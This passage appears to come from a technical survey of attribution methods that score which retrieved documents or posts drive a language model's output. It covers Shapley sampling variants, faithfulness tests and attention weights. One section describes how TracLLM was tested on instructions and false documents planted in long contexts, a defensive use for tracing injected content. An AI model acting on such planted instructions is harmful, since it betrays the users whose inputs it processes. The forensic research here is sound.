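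TextGenSHAP, from Enouen and colleagues, saves more calls by scoring only some of the words. It first samples orders of whole documents and marks those whose scores pass a threshold as important. It then samples new orders in which the important documents are added piece by piece and the others are still added whole. The experiments used passages, sentences and words as the three levels.

The method also handles answers that nobody specified in advance. It generates an answer after adding each item and, if the answer has changed, credits the new answer to the item just added. An item that changes the answer from correct to incorrect therefore gets a positive score for the incorrect answer, but no negative score for the correct one. If an answer appears, disappears and returns within one order, the method credits it twice, so the scores for that answer can sum to more than its final probability.

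Enouen and colleagues ran ordinary Shapley sampling on ten documents with 100 orders, using T5 language models on one graphics processor, and it took 12 to 20 hours per question. The hierarchy and a faster way of generating answers reduced this to about an hour or less. The faster generation stores the answers seen so far and checks in a single pass whether the model would give one of them again. If the check fails, the model generates a new answer, so the scores don't change.

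Another model in the same study encodes every document separately, so the method can compute the encodings once and reuse them for every coalition. Computing the document scores then took less than ten seconds. This doesn't work for most language models, because their encoding of a document depends on the text before it.

Ranking documents may need fewer orders than scoring them precisely. Enouen and colleagues used Shapley scores to re-rank retrieved passages on Natural Questions, a set of questions answerable from Wikipedia. A summary measure of how early the relevant passages appeared rose from 84.2 for the search system's ranking to 87.5 with ten orders and 88.5 with 100. On a second dataset with sparser labels, the Shapley ranking scored 77.3, below the search system's 80.2.

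The method's weakness is that its threshold can exclude important documents. If any one of five documents is enough to produce the answer, or if all five are required, each gets a score of 0.2. Enouen and colleagues used thresholds of 10 and 30 per cent in their speed tests. At 30 per cent, the method would score none of the words in these five documents, although together they determine the answer. A threshold based on the documents' rank would avoid this problem, but could still exclude a document whose sentences cancel each other out.

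### Keeping the best groups and dividing again

TracLLM, a method by Wang and colleagues, searches for the K texts that contribute most to an output, and it doesn't need the input to have a natural hierarchy. It splits the context in half and keeps halving the pieces until there are more than K groups. Then it scores the groups, keeps the K with the highest scores and halves those. It repeats these steps until each remaining group is a single text.

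For 200 passages and K = 5, the first round scores eight groups of 25 passages. Up to five more rounds follow, with at most ten groups each. Excluding a few calls for complete inputs, permutation sampling needs at most 52 new calls per order over the whole search, compared with 199 for scoring the passages directly. The calls also get shorter as the search discards text.

Wang and colleagues prove that the search finds every decisive text under these conditions:

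- The output appears exactly when all the decisive texts are present, or exactly when at least one of them is.
- The value function is 1 if the model gives the original output and 0 otherwise.
- The group scores are exact Shapley values.
- K is at least the number of decisive texts.

In the proof, a group with no decisive text never changes the output, so its Shapley value is zero. A group with a decisive text has a positive value because it changes the output in at least one order. If any one decisive text suffices, the group changes the output when it joins first, and if the output requires all of them, it does so when it joins last. At most K groups can contain a decisive text, so the search keeps all of them in every round.

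Outside these conditions, the search can discard a decisive text because its group scores low. Suppose K is 2 and one of four groups contains a text that raises the output by 0.50 and another text that lowers it by 0.45, so the group scores 0.05. If two other groups score 0.10 each, the search keeps those two and discards the most important text in the input. Repeating the search with the texts divided differently may separate the two opposing texts. Even then, the search will usually discard a text that mainly lowers the output, because it keeps only the highest scores.

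Sampling also weakens the guarantee, because the proof requires every possible order and the experiments used only 20. With five decisive groups, there is about a 6 per cent chance that at least one never changes the output in 20 orders. That group then ties with irrelevant groups for the last place, and the risk recurs in every round.

The complete method also scores each group by averaging only the highest 20 per cent of its marginal contributions, on the grounds that many orders reveal little about a text. It then repeats the search with leave-one-out scores and again with each group's effect alone, and each text keeps its highest score from the three searches. These changes help to find texts that matter only in some coalitions, but the results are no longer Shapley values. For example, a text that adds 0.3 in a fifth of the orders and subtracts 0.3 in the rest has a Shapley value of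 −0.18 but scores 0.3 under the 20 per cent rule.

Wang and colleagues tested TracLLM by planting instructions in long documents and trying to recover the passages that contained them. On documents averaging about 11,000 words, with five planted instructions, the results were:

| Method | Share of selected passages that were correct | Seconds per output |
|---|---|---|
| Each passage alone | 0.94 | 4 |
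| TracLLM | 0.94 | 404 |
| Shapley value, 5 orders | 0.68 | 456 |
| Shapley value, 20 orders | 0.95 | 1,876 |

TracLLM matched the larger Shapley sample in about a fifth of the time. But running the model on each passage alone did equally well and was about a hundred times faster, because each planted instruction was enough to produce the output. TracLLM did better when the output depended on two planted texts together. It found 95 per cent of the planted instructions, while the single-passage method found 14 per cent. With planted false documents, the figures were 91 and 36 per cent. Running the model on each passage alone is therefore a sensible first step, followed by a search such as TracLLM's if no passage produces the output by itself.

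### Sharing a score among similar documents

Cluster Shapley, from Ye and Yoganarasimhan, converts each retrieved document into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and clusters documents whose embeddings point in similar directions. It then treats each cluster as one player, computes its Shapley value, and divides that value equally among the cluster's documents. If eight reviews form four clusters, the number of summaries to generate and evaluate falls from 255 to 15.

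The clusters are specific to each query, and their maximum diameter controls the trade-off between computation and accuracy. With one document per cluster, the method returns ordinary Shapley values. Ye and Yoganarasimhan also bound the error and separate clustering error from sampling error. More sampling can reduce only the sampling error.

The test of Cluster Shapley used Amazon reviews of 24 products, with two queries per product and eight reviews per query. Cluster Shapley needed significantly fewer evaluations than permutation sampling or KernelSHAP to reach a given accuracy. Simple payment rules approximated exact Shapley values poorly. Equal shares had an average error of more than 150 per cent, and shares based on each review's relevance to the query had an average error of more than 30 per cent.

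The method assumes that documents with similar text make similar contributions. "The battery easily lasts a week" and "The battery barely lasts a week" may have similar embeddings, but they have opposite effects on a summary. If the method puts them in the same cluster, it gives them the same score.

Clustering can change the scores even when it groups exact copies. Suppose the input has two copies of one review and a third review that states the same fact in different words, and any one of the three is enough to produce the model's answer. Each has a Shapley value of 1/3. If the copies form a cluster, they get 1/4 each and the third review gets 1/2, which are also their Owen values. This change is an error if the aim is to estimate Shapley values, but it may be an advantage if the scores determine how much authors are paid, because a copy adds less to its author's total.

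### Scoring sources on each point of the answer

*MaxShapley*, the credit-sharing method described earlier, never runs the model with sources removed. If v(i, j) is the rating of how well source i supports key point j of the answer, and wⱼ is the point's weight, a coalition S is worth

U(S) = Σ wⱼ · max v(i, j),

where the sum runs over the key points and the maximum over the sources in S. By linearity, the Shapley values can be computed for one point at a time and then added.

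Consider two sources and two points, each with a weight of 0.5:

| | Point 1 | Point 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of source A | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Rating of source B | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Credit to A | 0.25 + 0.40 = 0.65 | 0.10 |
| Credit to B | 0.25 | 0.10 + 0.60 = 0.70 |

Both sources support point 1 up to 0.5, so they split that amount equally. Only A provides the remaining 0.4, so A gets all of it. Point 2 works the same way, with B as the stronger source. After weighting each point by 0.5, A gets 0.5 × (0.65 + 0.10) = 0.375 and B gets 0.5 × (0.25 + 0.70) = 0.475. These sum to 0.85, the value of both sources together.

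With more sources, the algorithm sorts the ratings for each point from lowest to highest. It then splits each gap between neighbouring ratings equally among the sources rated at or above the higher of the two. Ten sources and five key points require 50 ratings, while exact Shapley values based on new answers require generating and grading an answer for each of 1,024 coalitions.

On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several documents, *MaxShapley* used 5.4 per cent of the tokens of the exact calculation. KernelSHAP needed 15 times as many tokens as MaxShapley for similar quality, measured by overlap with the sources that people had marked as relevant (the number of sources in both sets divided by the number in either). MaxShapley scored 0.88 on this measure. Its rankings agreed less closely with exact Shapley values for judged answer quality, with a rank correlation above 0.5. Without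 ties, a correlation of 0.5 means that the two rankings put three quarters of the pairs of sources in the same order.

The additive structure fails when sources establish a point only in combination. If one source says Alice is taller than Bob and another says Bob is taller than Charlie, both may get a rating of zero for the claim that Alice is taller than Charlie. The scores also can't identify a harmful source, because adding a source never lowers a maximum. A document that misled the model can't score below zero, and it gets a positive score if it supports the false answer.

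### Bags in which a few items decide

In multiple instance learning, a model trains on bags of items with one label per bag. For example, a hospital may know that a tissue slide shows cancer without knowing which of the slide's thousands of image patches contain the tumour. A history of posts with a single label for the person has the same form. In such models, a few items often decide the label. *Model Agnostic Interpretability for Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Evers and Ramchurn, 2022) develops methods for scoring the items.

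Their sampling method ranks the items, then uses the ranking to choose which coalitions to run. In the earlier case where any one of five items is enough, keeping each item with a probability of 0.5 removes all five in only 3 per cent of coalitions. If the ranking identifies these five and the sampler keeps each with a probability of 0.2, that rises to 33 per cent, so their joint effect shows up much sooner.

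The best sampling probabilities depend on how the items combine. If the label requires all five relevant items, the sampler should keep them often. When each is kept with probability 0.8, all five are present in 33 per cent of coalitions. But a ranking based on running each item alone can't find them, so the sampler would treat them like the hundreds of irrelevant items. Uneven probabilities also change what a linear surrogate's weights mean, so the weights don't in general equal Shapley or Banzhaf values.

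### Very large populations

When a set contains so many items that no single one has much effect, a smooth path can replace the random orders. Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley developed the theory in *Values of Non-Atomic Games* (1974). For example, a simulation might have a million agents of several types and an output that depends only on how many agents of each type are present. When half the agents have joined in random order, about half of each type will be present. For a type with 10,000 agents, that is about 5,000, with a standard deviation of about 50. Almost every order therefore passes through nearly the same mixtures, so following the path on which all types grow in proportion is enough.

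Let f(x) be the output with xₐ agents of each type a. The total score of type a is

xₐ · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xₐ (t·x) dt.

The derivative measures the effect of adding a few more agents of type a when a fraction t of every type is present. By the chain rule, the scores of all types sum to f(x) − f(0). Integrated gradients uses the same integral to score the input features of a neural network.

For example, suppose the output is a·b², where a and b are the fractions of type A and type B agents that are present. Along the path both fractions equal t, so type A scores ∫ t² dt = 1/3 and type B scores ∫ 2t² dt = 2/3. If each type were a single player instead, each would get 1/2, because the output is zero unless both are present. The path gives more to type B because the output rises twice as fast with b as with a along it.

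The number of runs doesn't depend on population size. With five types, estimating the slopes at 20 points along the path takes six runs per point, or 120 in total. If the simulation is differentiable, one backward pass per point gives all the slopes.

The approximation requires a smooth output and many agents of each type. If the output jumps from 0 to 1 when a quarter of the agents are present, the slope is zero everywhere except at the jump. A sample of 20 points will probably miss the jump, in which case every type scores zero. You can detect this error by comparing the sum of the scores with f(x) − f(0).

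A single influential agent, such as a central bank, needs different treatment because a fraction of it has no clear meaning. It can be a separate player that joins at a random point on the path. Its score is the output with the bank minus the output without it when a fraction t of the other agents is present, averaged over all t from 0 to 1.

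## Checking scores against what the model does

Scores can be wrong because of a coding error, too small a sample of coalitions, or a method that doesn't suit the model. An analyst can find many of these errors by running the model on further coalitions and comparing its outputs with those predicted from the scores. Scores are more faithful when these predictions are closer to the model's outputs.

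All the tests below use the same small example. A classifier returns 0.10 for an empty history. Posts A and B state the same fact, which adds 0.40 whether one or both are present. Post C always adds 0.30 and post D adds nothing, so the full history gets 0.80.

| | A | B | C | D | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Leave-one-out score | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |

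### Checking the sum

The cheapest test applies to any method that promises efficiency. It computes

residual = v(N) − v(∅) − Σ φᵢ,

which should be zero. For the Shapley values above, it is 0.80 − 0.10 − 0.70 = 0. A residual of 0.10 would point to an error, such as a base value that came from a different kind of removal. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, left this check switched on in their software and treated a failure as a bug, not as rounding error. Leave-one-out scores have no such total to meet, so their sum of 0.30 is no cause for concern.

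Passing the test is only weak evidence that the individual scores are right, because giving every post 0.175 also produces a sum of 0.70. Permutation sampling and KernelSHAP match the total by construction, so they pass even with too few coalitions to estimate each score accurately.

### Removing the top items, then keeping only them

Let Tₖ be the k items with the highest scores. The removal test measures how far the output falls without them, and the keep-only test measures what the model returns when it sees nothing else:

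drop(k) = v(N) − v(N∖Tₖ), and keep(k) = v(Tₖ).

Plotting both against k gives two curves. With good scores, the drop rises early and the keep-only output soon approaches v(N). Ranking the example's posts by Shapley value, with the tie between A and B broken in favour of A, gives:

| k | Top posts | Drop after removing them | Output with only them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 2 | C, A | 0.30 | 0.80 |
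| 3 | C, A, B | 0.70 | 0.80 |

Removing post A as well as C leaves the drop at 0.30, because B still supplies the same fact as A. The keep-only test does detect A's contribution, since keeping just C and A restores the full output of 0.80. Leave-one-out scores put C first but can't separate the other three posts, so D may come second instead of A. Removing C and D also lowers the output by 0.30, so the removal test can't distinguish the two rankings, but the keep-only test can, because keeping just C and D gives an output of only 0.40. When items work only together, the removal test is more informative, because removing one item lowers the output, while keeping only some of them doesn't raise it.

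Even exact Shapley values don't always give the best curve. Removing A and B lowers the output by 0.40, more than removing C and A does, and A alone gives a higher output (0.50) than C alone (0.40). A poor curve may therefore mean that no single ranking can describe how the items combine, in which case more sampling won't improve it.

For text, Cohen-Wang and colleagues remove the k highest-scoring sentences, for k = 1, 3 and 5, and measure the drop in the log-probability of the original response. If removing the top sentence lowers that probability from 0.50 to 0.05, the drop is log(0.50) − log(0.05) = 2.3. Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, instead record whether the predicted class changes, and average the result over all k. Their measure suits a reader who cares only about the predicted class,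 but it misses a fall in that class's probability from 0.95 to 0.55, because the prediction stays the same.

Sun and colleagues compared scores for single tokens with scores for pairs of phrases, using two models and two tasks that require relating one text to another. The token scores did better on the removal test, while the phrase-pair scores did better on the keep-only test. If a paper reports only one of these tests, the choice of test can therefore determine which method looks better.

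If some scores are negative, the ranking should use their signs. Removing the items with the most positive scores should lower the output, and removing those with the most negative scores should raise it. Ranking by absolute size mixes the two groups, and their effects can cancel.

### The linear datamodeling score

Both curves mainly test the top of the ranking. The linear datamodeling score, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues adopted from research on training data, tests whether all the scores together predict the effect of arbitrary ablations:

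1. Draw m random coalitions that the scoring method hasn't used.
2. Add up the scores of the items in each coalition. This sum is the predicted output, apart from a constant that doesn't affect the ranking.
3. Run the model on each coalition to get the actual output.
4. Compute Spearman's rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs.

Without ties, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (m (m² − 1)),

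where d is the difference between a coalition's two ranks. For four coalitions from the example and the Shapley values:

| Posts kept | Sum of scores | Output | Rank by sum | Rank by output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0 | 0.10 | 1 | 1 |
| B, D | 0.20 | 0.50 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.40 | 3 | 2 |
| A, C | 0.50 | 0.80 | 4 | 4 |

The squared differences sum to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.80. The leave-one-out scores give a ρ of only 0.45, because they predict that B and D together will do no better than D alone.

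Four coalitions are far too few for a real test, because a random ranking would reach a correlation of 0.80 or more 17 per cent of the time. With 100 coalitions, scores unrelated to the output would give correlations centred on zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.10.

The coalitions have to be new because a surrogate can overfit the ones used to fit it. With 98 sentences and 32 ablations, a linear surrogate without a regularization penalty can reproduce all 32 outputs exactly and still predict the output of a new ablation badly.

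The linear datamodeling score uses only ranks, so multiplying every attribution score by ten leaves it unchanged. A high value therefore doesn't show that a predicted effect of 0.30 is the right size. The R² in the SPEX tests does penalise errors in size. The linear datamodeling score can also be high when the attributions are wrong about a repeated fact. The usual coalitions keep each item with a probability of one half, so they almost never leave out every copy of a fact that ten documents repeat. If that fact decides the answer, the correlation depends almost entirely on items that matter less.

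### Comparing with random items

A drop of 0.30 is hard to interpret on its own, because removing any two posts might do the same. The control is to remove k random items many times and average the drops. In the example, the average drop is 0.08 for one random post, 0.22 for two and 0.43 for three. The Shapley ranking's drops of 0.30, 0.30 and 0.70 are all larger, though the difference is small for two posts.

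The control matters most when removal itself affects the output, as in the sum-pooled model that adds 0.5 for every post. Removing five posts from that model lowers the output by 2.5 just because there are fewer posts. If removing the top five lowers it by 3.0, only 0.5 of that drop depends on which posts were removed.

The random sets should also match the top set in length. Removing more text usually changes the model's output more, and three long posts may contain 600 words while three random ones contain 90. Sun and colleagues had this problem because one method's top item was a single token and another's was a pair of phrases. They made every method remove the same number of distinct tokens from a given input, and matched their random baseline to the average number removed.

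To express the comparison as a p-value, count the random sets whose drop is at least as large as that of the top items:

p = (1 + count) / (1 + number of random sets).

If 2 of 99 random sets do as well, p is 0.03. For the keep-only test, the same control keeps k random items.

### Repeating with new random seeds

A last check is to compute the scores again with a different random sample. Suppose an analyst estimates the example's Shapley values from ten orders. Post C gets exactly 0.30 every time. In each order, whichever of posts A and B comes first gets 0.40, so their estimates vary between samples. One of them overtakes C in about 11 per cent of runs. Which of A and B ranks higher depends on chance, so a single run is not enough evidence to name A as the second most important post.

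Averaging the rank correlation over all pairs of R runs summarises the agreement:

mean ρ = 2 / (R (R − 1)) · Σ ρ(run r, run s).

If the pairwise correlations between three runs are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, their mean is 0.8. The top-ranked item can change between runs even when the overall correlation is high, so it also helps to count how often each item appears in the top k.

Training the model again with a new seed shows whether other copies rely on the same posts. A new copy may make the same predictions from different posts, so scores that differ between copies can each be correct for their own model. Repeating the scoring without retraining is enough to support a claim about one deployed classifier, but a claim that classifiers of this type rely on posts about school also requires retraining.

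### Why these tests favour scores based on removal

A method that computes its scores by removing items has an advantage when the test also removes items. For k = 1, a method does best by picking the item whose removal causes the largest drop. An item's leave-one-out score is defined as the drop from removing it, so no other method can beat leave-one-out. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call it an "oracle" for this reason. ContextCite has a similar advantage on the linear datamodeling score, since it fits its weights to the same kind of random coalition that the test uses.

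A test that removes items the same way the scoring method did also repeats any errors caused by removal. If an irrelevant document gets a high leave-one-out score only because masking it leaves a gap, the test creates the same gap and seems to confirm the score. *Double Trouble* found a similar effect in rankings of methods, where each way of removing words favoured the method that used it.

This circularity does no harm when someone wants to know what the model would return without a document. They can run the model without it, treat that output as the right answer, and test how well scores that take less compute predict it. The circularity becomes a problem when someone takes a good result as proof that the scores describe how the model processes normal inputs.

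Several checks depend less on artificial inputs. The analyst can compute scores with one kind of removal and test them with another, such as replacing a post instead of deleting it. If posts arrive over time, the latest post's leave-one-out score compares two real histories, the person's history before that post and the history including it. The analyst can also insert evidence with a known effect and check whether the method detects it. Success shows only that the method can detect evidence like the inserted kind, which is often stronger and less repetitive than what people write.

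### Attention weights as scores

Many models that read posts produce numbers that look like scores without removing any posts. In *Psychiatric Scale Guided Risky Post Screening for Early Detection of Depression*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022) built a classifier that reads up to 16 of a Reddit user's posts. It turns each post into a vector, gives the posts attention weights that sum to one, and classifies the weighted average of the vectors. For one example user with depression, a post about taking antidepressants for the first time had a weight of 0.202, while a post about films and television had 0.021. Equal weights for 16 posts would be 0.0625. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the weights are useful explanations, but they don't remove the posts to see whether the prediction changes.

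The model's own formula shows why the two can differ. The final layer is linear, so the log-odds are Σ αₖ zₖ plus a constant, where αₖ is the attention weight of post k and zₖ is the evidence that the final layer reads from its vector. Let m = Σ αₖ zₖ be the weighted average of the evidence. If post k disappears and the other weights are rescaled to sum to one, the log-odds fall by

αₖ / (1 − αₖ) · (zₖ − m).

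Removing a post with average evidence has no effect, however high its attention weight. Removing a post with a weight of 0.202 and evidence 0.5 above the average changes the output by 0.13, while removing one with a weight of only 0.0625 and evidence 4 above the average changes it by 0.27. Attention weights also have no sign, so they don't show whether a post raises or lowers the output.

This calculation assumes that the other vectors stay the same, but in this classifier they don't, because a transformer mixes information between the posts before the weighted average. One post's vector may therefore carry evidence from another post.

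Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, made the best-known case against using attention weights as explanations. They compared the weights with gradients and leave-one-out scores on a variety of language tasks, and often found no correlation. They then changed the attention weights while leaving the rest of the model alone. Randomly shuffling them often had little effect on the output. They also searched for weights that were as different as possible from the original ones but kept the output within a small tolerance, and often found them. They argued that if two very different sets of weights lead to the same prediction, there is no special reason to treat either as the explanation.

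Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that this search was too free. It separated the weights from the parameters that compute them, and it chose new weights for each input independently. The result may be a set of weights that no trained model would produce. They proposed four alternative tests:

- replacing the weights with equal ones, to see whether the task needs attention at all;
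- retraining with several seeds, to see how much the weights vary normally;
- giving the weights to a simpler model, to see whether they help it;
- training a whole model to make the same predictions with different attention.

"Attention is not not Explanation" (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) trained alternative models to make similar predictions to the original model with different attention weights. The alternative weights were less useful to a simpler model than the original weights. The paper concluded that the earlier "Attention is not Explanation" (Jain and Wallace, 2019) hadn't ruled out attention as an explanation.

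The outcome also depends on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried to train alternative models with different attention for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another. The training failed on both tasks, although it worked for classification. Perhaps a model that has to find one particular fact has fewer ways to spread its attention.

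For item scores, much of this dispute is about whether the weights predict the effect of removing an item. The objections to the search for alternative weights don't apply to the poor correlation with leave-one-out scores. But the evidence for that poor correlation comes mostly from models that classify text, as *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) points out, and generative models have many more attention heads (separate attention calculations, each with its own weights).

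Averaging over all those heads can hide what matters. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined prompts that tell a language model not to use a certain word. Among the prompts where the model was most inclined to use the word, the average attention weights were almost the same whether it obeyed or disobeyed. The forbidden word in the instruction received 0.012 of the attention when the model obeyed and 0.011 when it disobeyed, and the words "Do not" received 0.006 in both cases.

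### Learning which attention heads to trust

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, keep the heads separate. Their method, AT2, gives item i the score

τᵢ = Σ θₕ · aₕ(i),

where the sum runs over all heads in all layers, aₕ(i) is the attention that head h gives to the item while the model writes the response, and θₕ is a learned number for how far to rely on that head.

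Suppose one head gives sentence 1 a weight of 0.30 and sentence 2 a weight of 0.10, and a second head gives them 0.10 and 0.50. Averaging the heads ranks sentence 2 first, with a score of 0.30 to sentence 1's 0.20. If ablations show that only the first head's weights track what the model uses, θ might multiply that head's weights by 1 and the second head's by 0.1. Adding the results gives sentence 1 a score of 0.31 and sentence 2 a score of 0.15.

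To learn the θ values, AT2 runs 32 random ablations on each of 2,000 training examples and chooses the values whose predictions correlate best with the log-odds of the responses. This takes 64,000 model calls, but it only has to be done once per model. Scoring a new response then takes less than half the time of a single model call. After about 2,000 responses, AT2 has used less compute in total than fitting a new surrogate from 32 ablations for each response.

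The tests covered summaries and answers from two language models, with 400 examples per dataset. They measured both the drop after removing the top five items and the linear datamodeling score. AT2 did about as well as surrogates fitted with many ablations for each response. It consistently beat average attention, which did badly for one of the models. It did almost as well when trained on examples from a general dataset as when trained on examples from the task itself. It also worked when the items were sentences in a reasoning model's intermediate thoughts.

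AT2 is both trained and tested on ablations, so these results show that attention contains enough information to predict the effects of removal. They don't support using raw attention weights, which lack the learned θ values. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tested whether the scores could improve answers to questions from HotpotQA. They kept only the highest-scoring passages and let the model answer again. The answers improved, and by more than when passages were selected with surrogates fitted to 32 ablations.

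*MULTATTNATTRIB* (2026) also selects attention heads, but for documents with both text and images, using 90 labelled examples. On 608 test questions, it located the labelled evidence much better than the same model did when prompted to cite its sources. However, the labels mark evidence that supports the answer, so this is a test of corroborative attribution.

### Preferences built into the methods

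A method can also favour certain positions or words regardless of what the model does. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, tested this on a task with nothing to learn. They generated sequences of about 20 tokens, such as random periods and commas, and gave each sequence a random label. They trained two language models, BERT and the newer ModernBERT, ten times each with different seeds. As expected, the models did no better than chance.

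Six attribution methods then scored the tokens of 1,000 test sequences, and Kamp and colleagues recorded where the top token stood. Without any bias, every position should come top equally often. They measured the departure from this on a scale from 0 to 1. The table compares LIME with the plain gradient, which scores a token by how sensitive the output is to small changes in its vector:

| Sequences made of | Gradient, BERT | Gradient, ModernBERT | LIME, BERT | LIME, ModernBERT |
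|---|---|---|---|---|
| "table", "the" and periods | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| periods and commas | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| different punctuation marks | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.03 |

The gradient strongly favoured the start of the input for ModernBERT on the sequences of periods and commas. ModernBERT had less position bias than BERT on two of the three datasets and the same on the third, but more bias towards particular tokens on all three.

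Some of this bias may come from the models, since a trained network can respond more to the first token even when the labels are random. That can't explain the differences between methods, because all six were run on the same models.

The removal and keep-only tests failed to reveal the problem. On the sequences of different punctuation marks, the average changes in output were between −0.07 and 0.01 for every method, including the gradient. No token had much effect, so neither test had much to measure. Each method still ranked one token highest in every sequence. Before interpreting a ranking, an analyst should therefore check that the top item's effect is large enough to matter.

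A second experiment used a task that the models learned almost perfectly, detecting whether a text describes causes and effects. Each text had three sentences, and either all of them described causes and effects or none did. Every set of three appeared in all six orders, so if position played no role, the highest-scoring token would fall in each of the three positions a third of the time. For BERT, it fell somewhat more often in the last sentence. The model itself may rely more on the last sentence, and if so, a faithful method should show that.

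The same design works for posts or documents. An evaluator can reorder the items, recompute the scores, and count how often the top score moves with the item or stays at the same position. If it stays at the same position, removing items directly in both orders can show whether the model depends on that position or the attribution method produces the effect.

### Agreement between methods is weak evidence

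When several methods rank the same items highest, the ranking seems more credible. But methods can agree because they share assumptions. In a linear model, three common methods (SHAP, integrated gradients and the gradient multiplied by the change in input) all reduce to the same formula. Feature j gets

wⱼ (xⱼ − bⱼ),

where wⱼ is its weight, xⱼ its value and bⱼ its average value in the reference data. The methods then agree perfectly as a matter of algebra, and running all three adds no evidence.

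Xie and Al-Moubayed tested how far agreement goes together with accuracy. They scored internal features of GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, and not items in its input. An internal feature is a pattern of activity in the network, which a second network called a sparse autoencoder had extracted. The study proceeded as follows:

1. They passed sentences from film reviews through the model and recorded the features active at the last token.
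2. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from these features whether a sentence was positive or negative. One probe was linear and the other was a small neural network.
3. They scored 116 features by their effect on each probe's output, using SHAP, integrated gradients and the gradient method.
4. They strengthened each feature inside GPT-2 Small and measured how much this changed the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

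For the neural-network probe, the three methods agreed at rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80, but their correlations with the size of the measured effects were only 0.28 for SHAP and integrated gradients and 0.20 for the gradient method. Their correlations with the direction of the effects were between −0.16 and −0.03, and none differed reliably from zero. For the linear probe, where the methods are identical, the correlation with effect size was 0.26. The probe's plain weights, which require no attribution method, predicted direction better than any of the three, with a correlation of 0.41.

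The scores describe the probes, while the effects come from the language model. A probe can use a feature that GPT-2 Small barely uses when it chooses the next word, so the study doesn't show that the methods explained the probes badly. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this mismatch deliberately because researchers use such scores to draw conclusions about the language model. For input items, the scores and the removal effects normally come from the same model, so their correlation could be much higher. The study does show that methods can agree well with each other while all of them miss the effect of interest.

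The results were also sensitive to sampling. When the study drew 20 features at a time with ten different seeds, no correlation remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

Disagreement between methods is more informative than agreement. In the random-label experiments by Kamp and colleagues, the method whose position preferences differed most from the others' was also furthest from an even spread, for all three datasets and both models. The same was true of token preferences in four of six cases. An outlier is therefore worth checking, but it can still be right. If four gradient methods disagree with a direct removal about the effect of removing a post, the removal is correct because it measures that effect directly.

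Xie and Al-Moubayed also tested the scores on edits with a known effect on sentiment. They made 100 edits that added an emotional clause to a neutral sentence and 100 that deleted the only emotional word from a sentence, then checked whether the scores on the edited sentence identified the features that had changed. A changed feature outscored an unchanged one 79 per cent of the time after an addition, but only 52 per cent after a deletion, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Scores for input items are even more limited, because a post deleted from the history has no score at all. Measuring its effect requires a comparison with the original history.

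## Summarising many scores: does the model rely on a few items?

Scores that pass these checks are still a list of 30 or 300 numbers. Researchers usually find out whether the model relies on a few items or on many by converting the scores into shares of a total and measuring how uneven the shares are. These measures can mislead because they also depend on the length of the input, repeated evidence and estimation noise.

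### Shares and measures of concentration

An item's share is its absolute score divided by the sum of all absolute scores:

pᵢ = |φᵢ| / Σ |φⱼ|.

The shares sum to one, and are undefined if every score is zero. Suppose five posts have Shapley values of 0.40, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 and −0.05. Their absolute values sum to 0.80, so the shares are 0.50, 0.25, 0.125, 0.0625 and 0.0625. The common measures of concentration are:

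| Measure | Definition | The five posts | n equal shares | One item has everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 share | largest share | 0.50 | 1/n | 1 |
| Top-k share | sum of the k largest shares | 0.75 for k = 2 | k/n | 1 |
| Shannon entropy, H | −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ | 1.30 | ln n | 0 |
| Normalised entropy | H / ln n | 0.81 | 1 | 0 |
| Effective number of items | exp(H) | 3.7 | n | 1 |
| Gini coefficient | (2/n) Σ r · p₍ᵣ₎ − (n + 1)/n | 0.425 | 0 | (n − 1)/n |

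In the last row, p₍ᵣ₎ is the r-th smallest share. As the shares become more even, entropy rises and the top shares and the Gini coefficient fall. The effective number is the number of equally important items that would have the same entropy.

In *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020) defined these shares and proposed their entropy as a measure of an explanation's complexity. They wanted explanations with low entropy because people can't take in much information at once. But a wrong explanation can also have low entropy. If a faulty method gives all the credit to one irrelevant post, the entropy is zero. Entropy therefore measures how concentrated the scores are, which describes the model's reliance only if the scores are faithful.

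Effective complexity addresses this by running the model. In their survey of explanation measures, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, credit it to Nguyen and Martínez, who defined it as the smallest number of top-ranked features that keeps the expected loss below a tolerance. The expectation is over possible values of the other features. For items, a simple version is

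k* = the smallest k for which |v(N) − v(Tₖ)| ≤ ε,

where Tₖ contains the k highest-ranked items and ε is the tolerance. If the five posts' effects add up and the base value is 0.10, the full output is 0.80. Keeping the top post gives 0.50, the top two give 0.70 and the top three give 0.80. Effective complexity is then two with a tolerance of 0.15 and three with a tolerance of 0.05, so it helps to report the whole curve.

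Effective complexity tests only sets of the top-ranked items, so it can miss a smaller set that is sufficient. In the four-post example used for the faithfulness tests, post C ranks first, but keeping only A gives a higher output than keeping only C. With a tolerance of 0.35, A alone is sufficient, but effective complexity is two because the method tests C first and then C with A.

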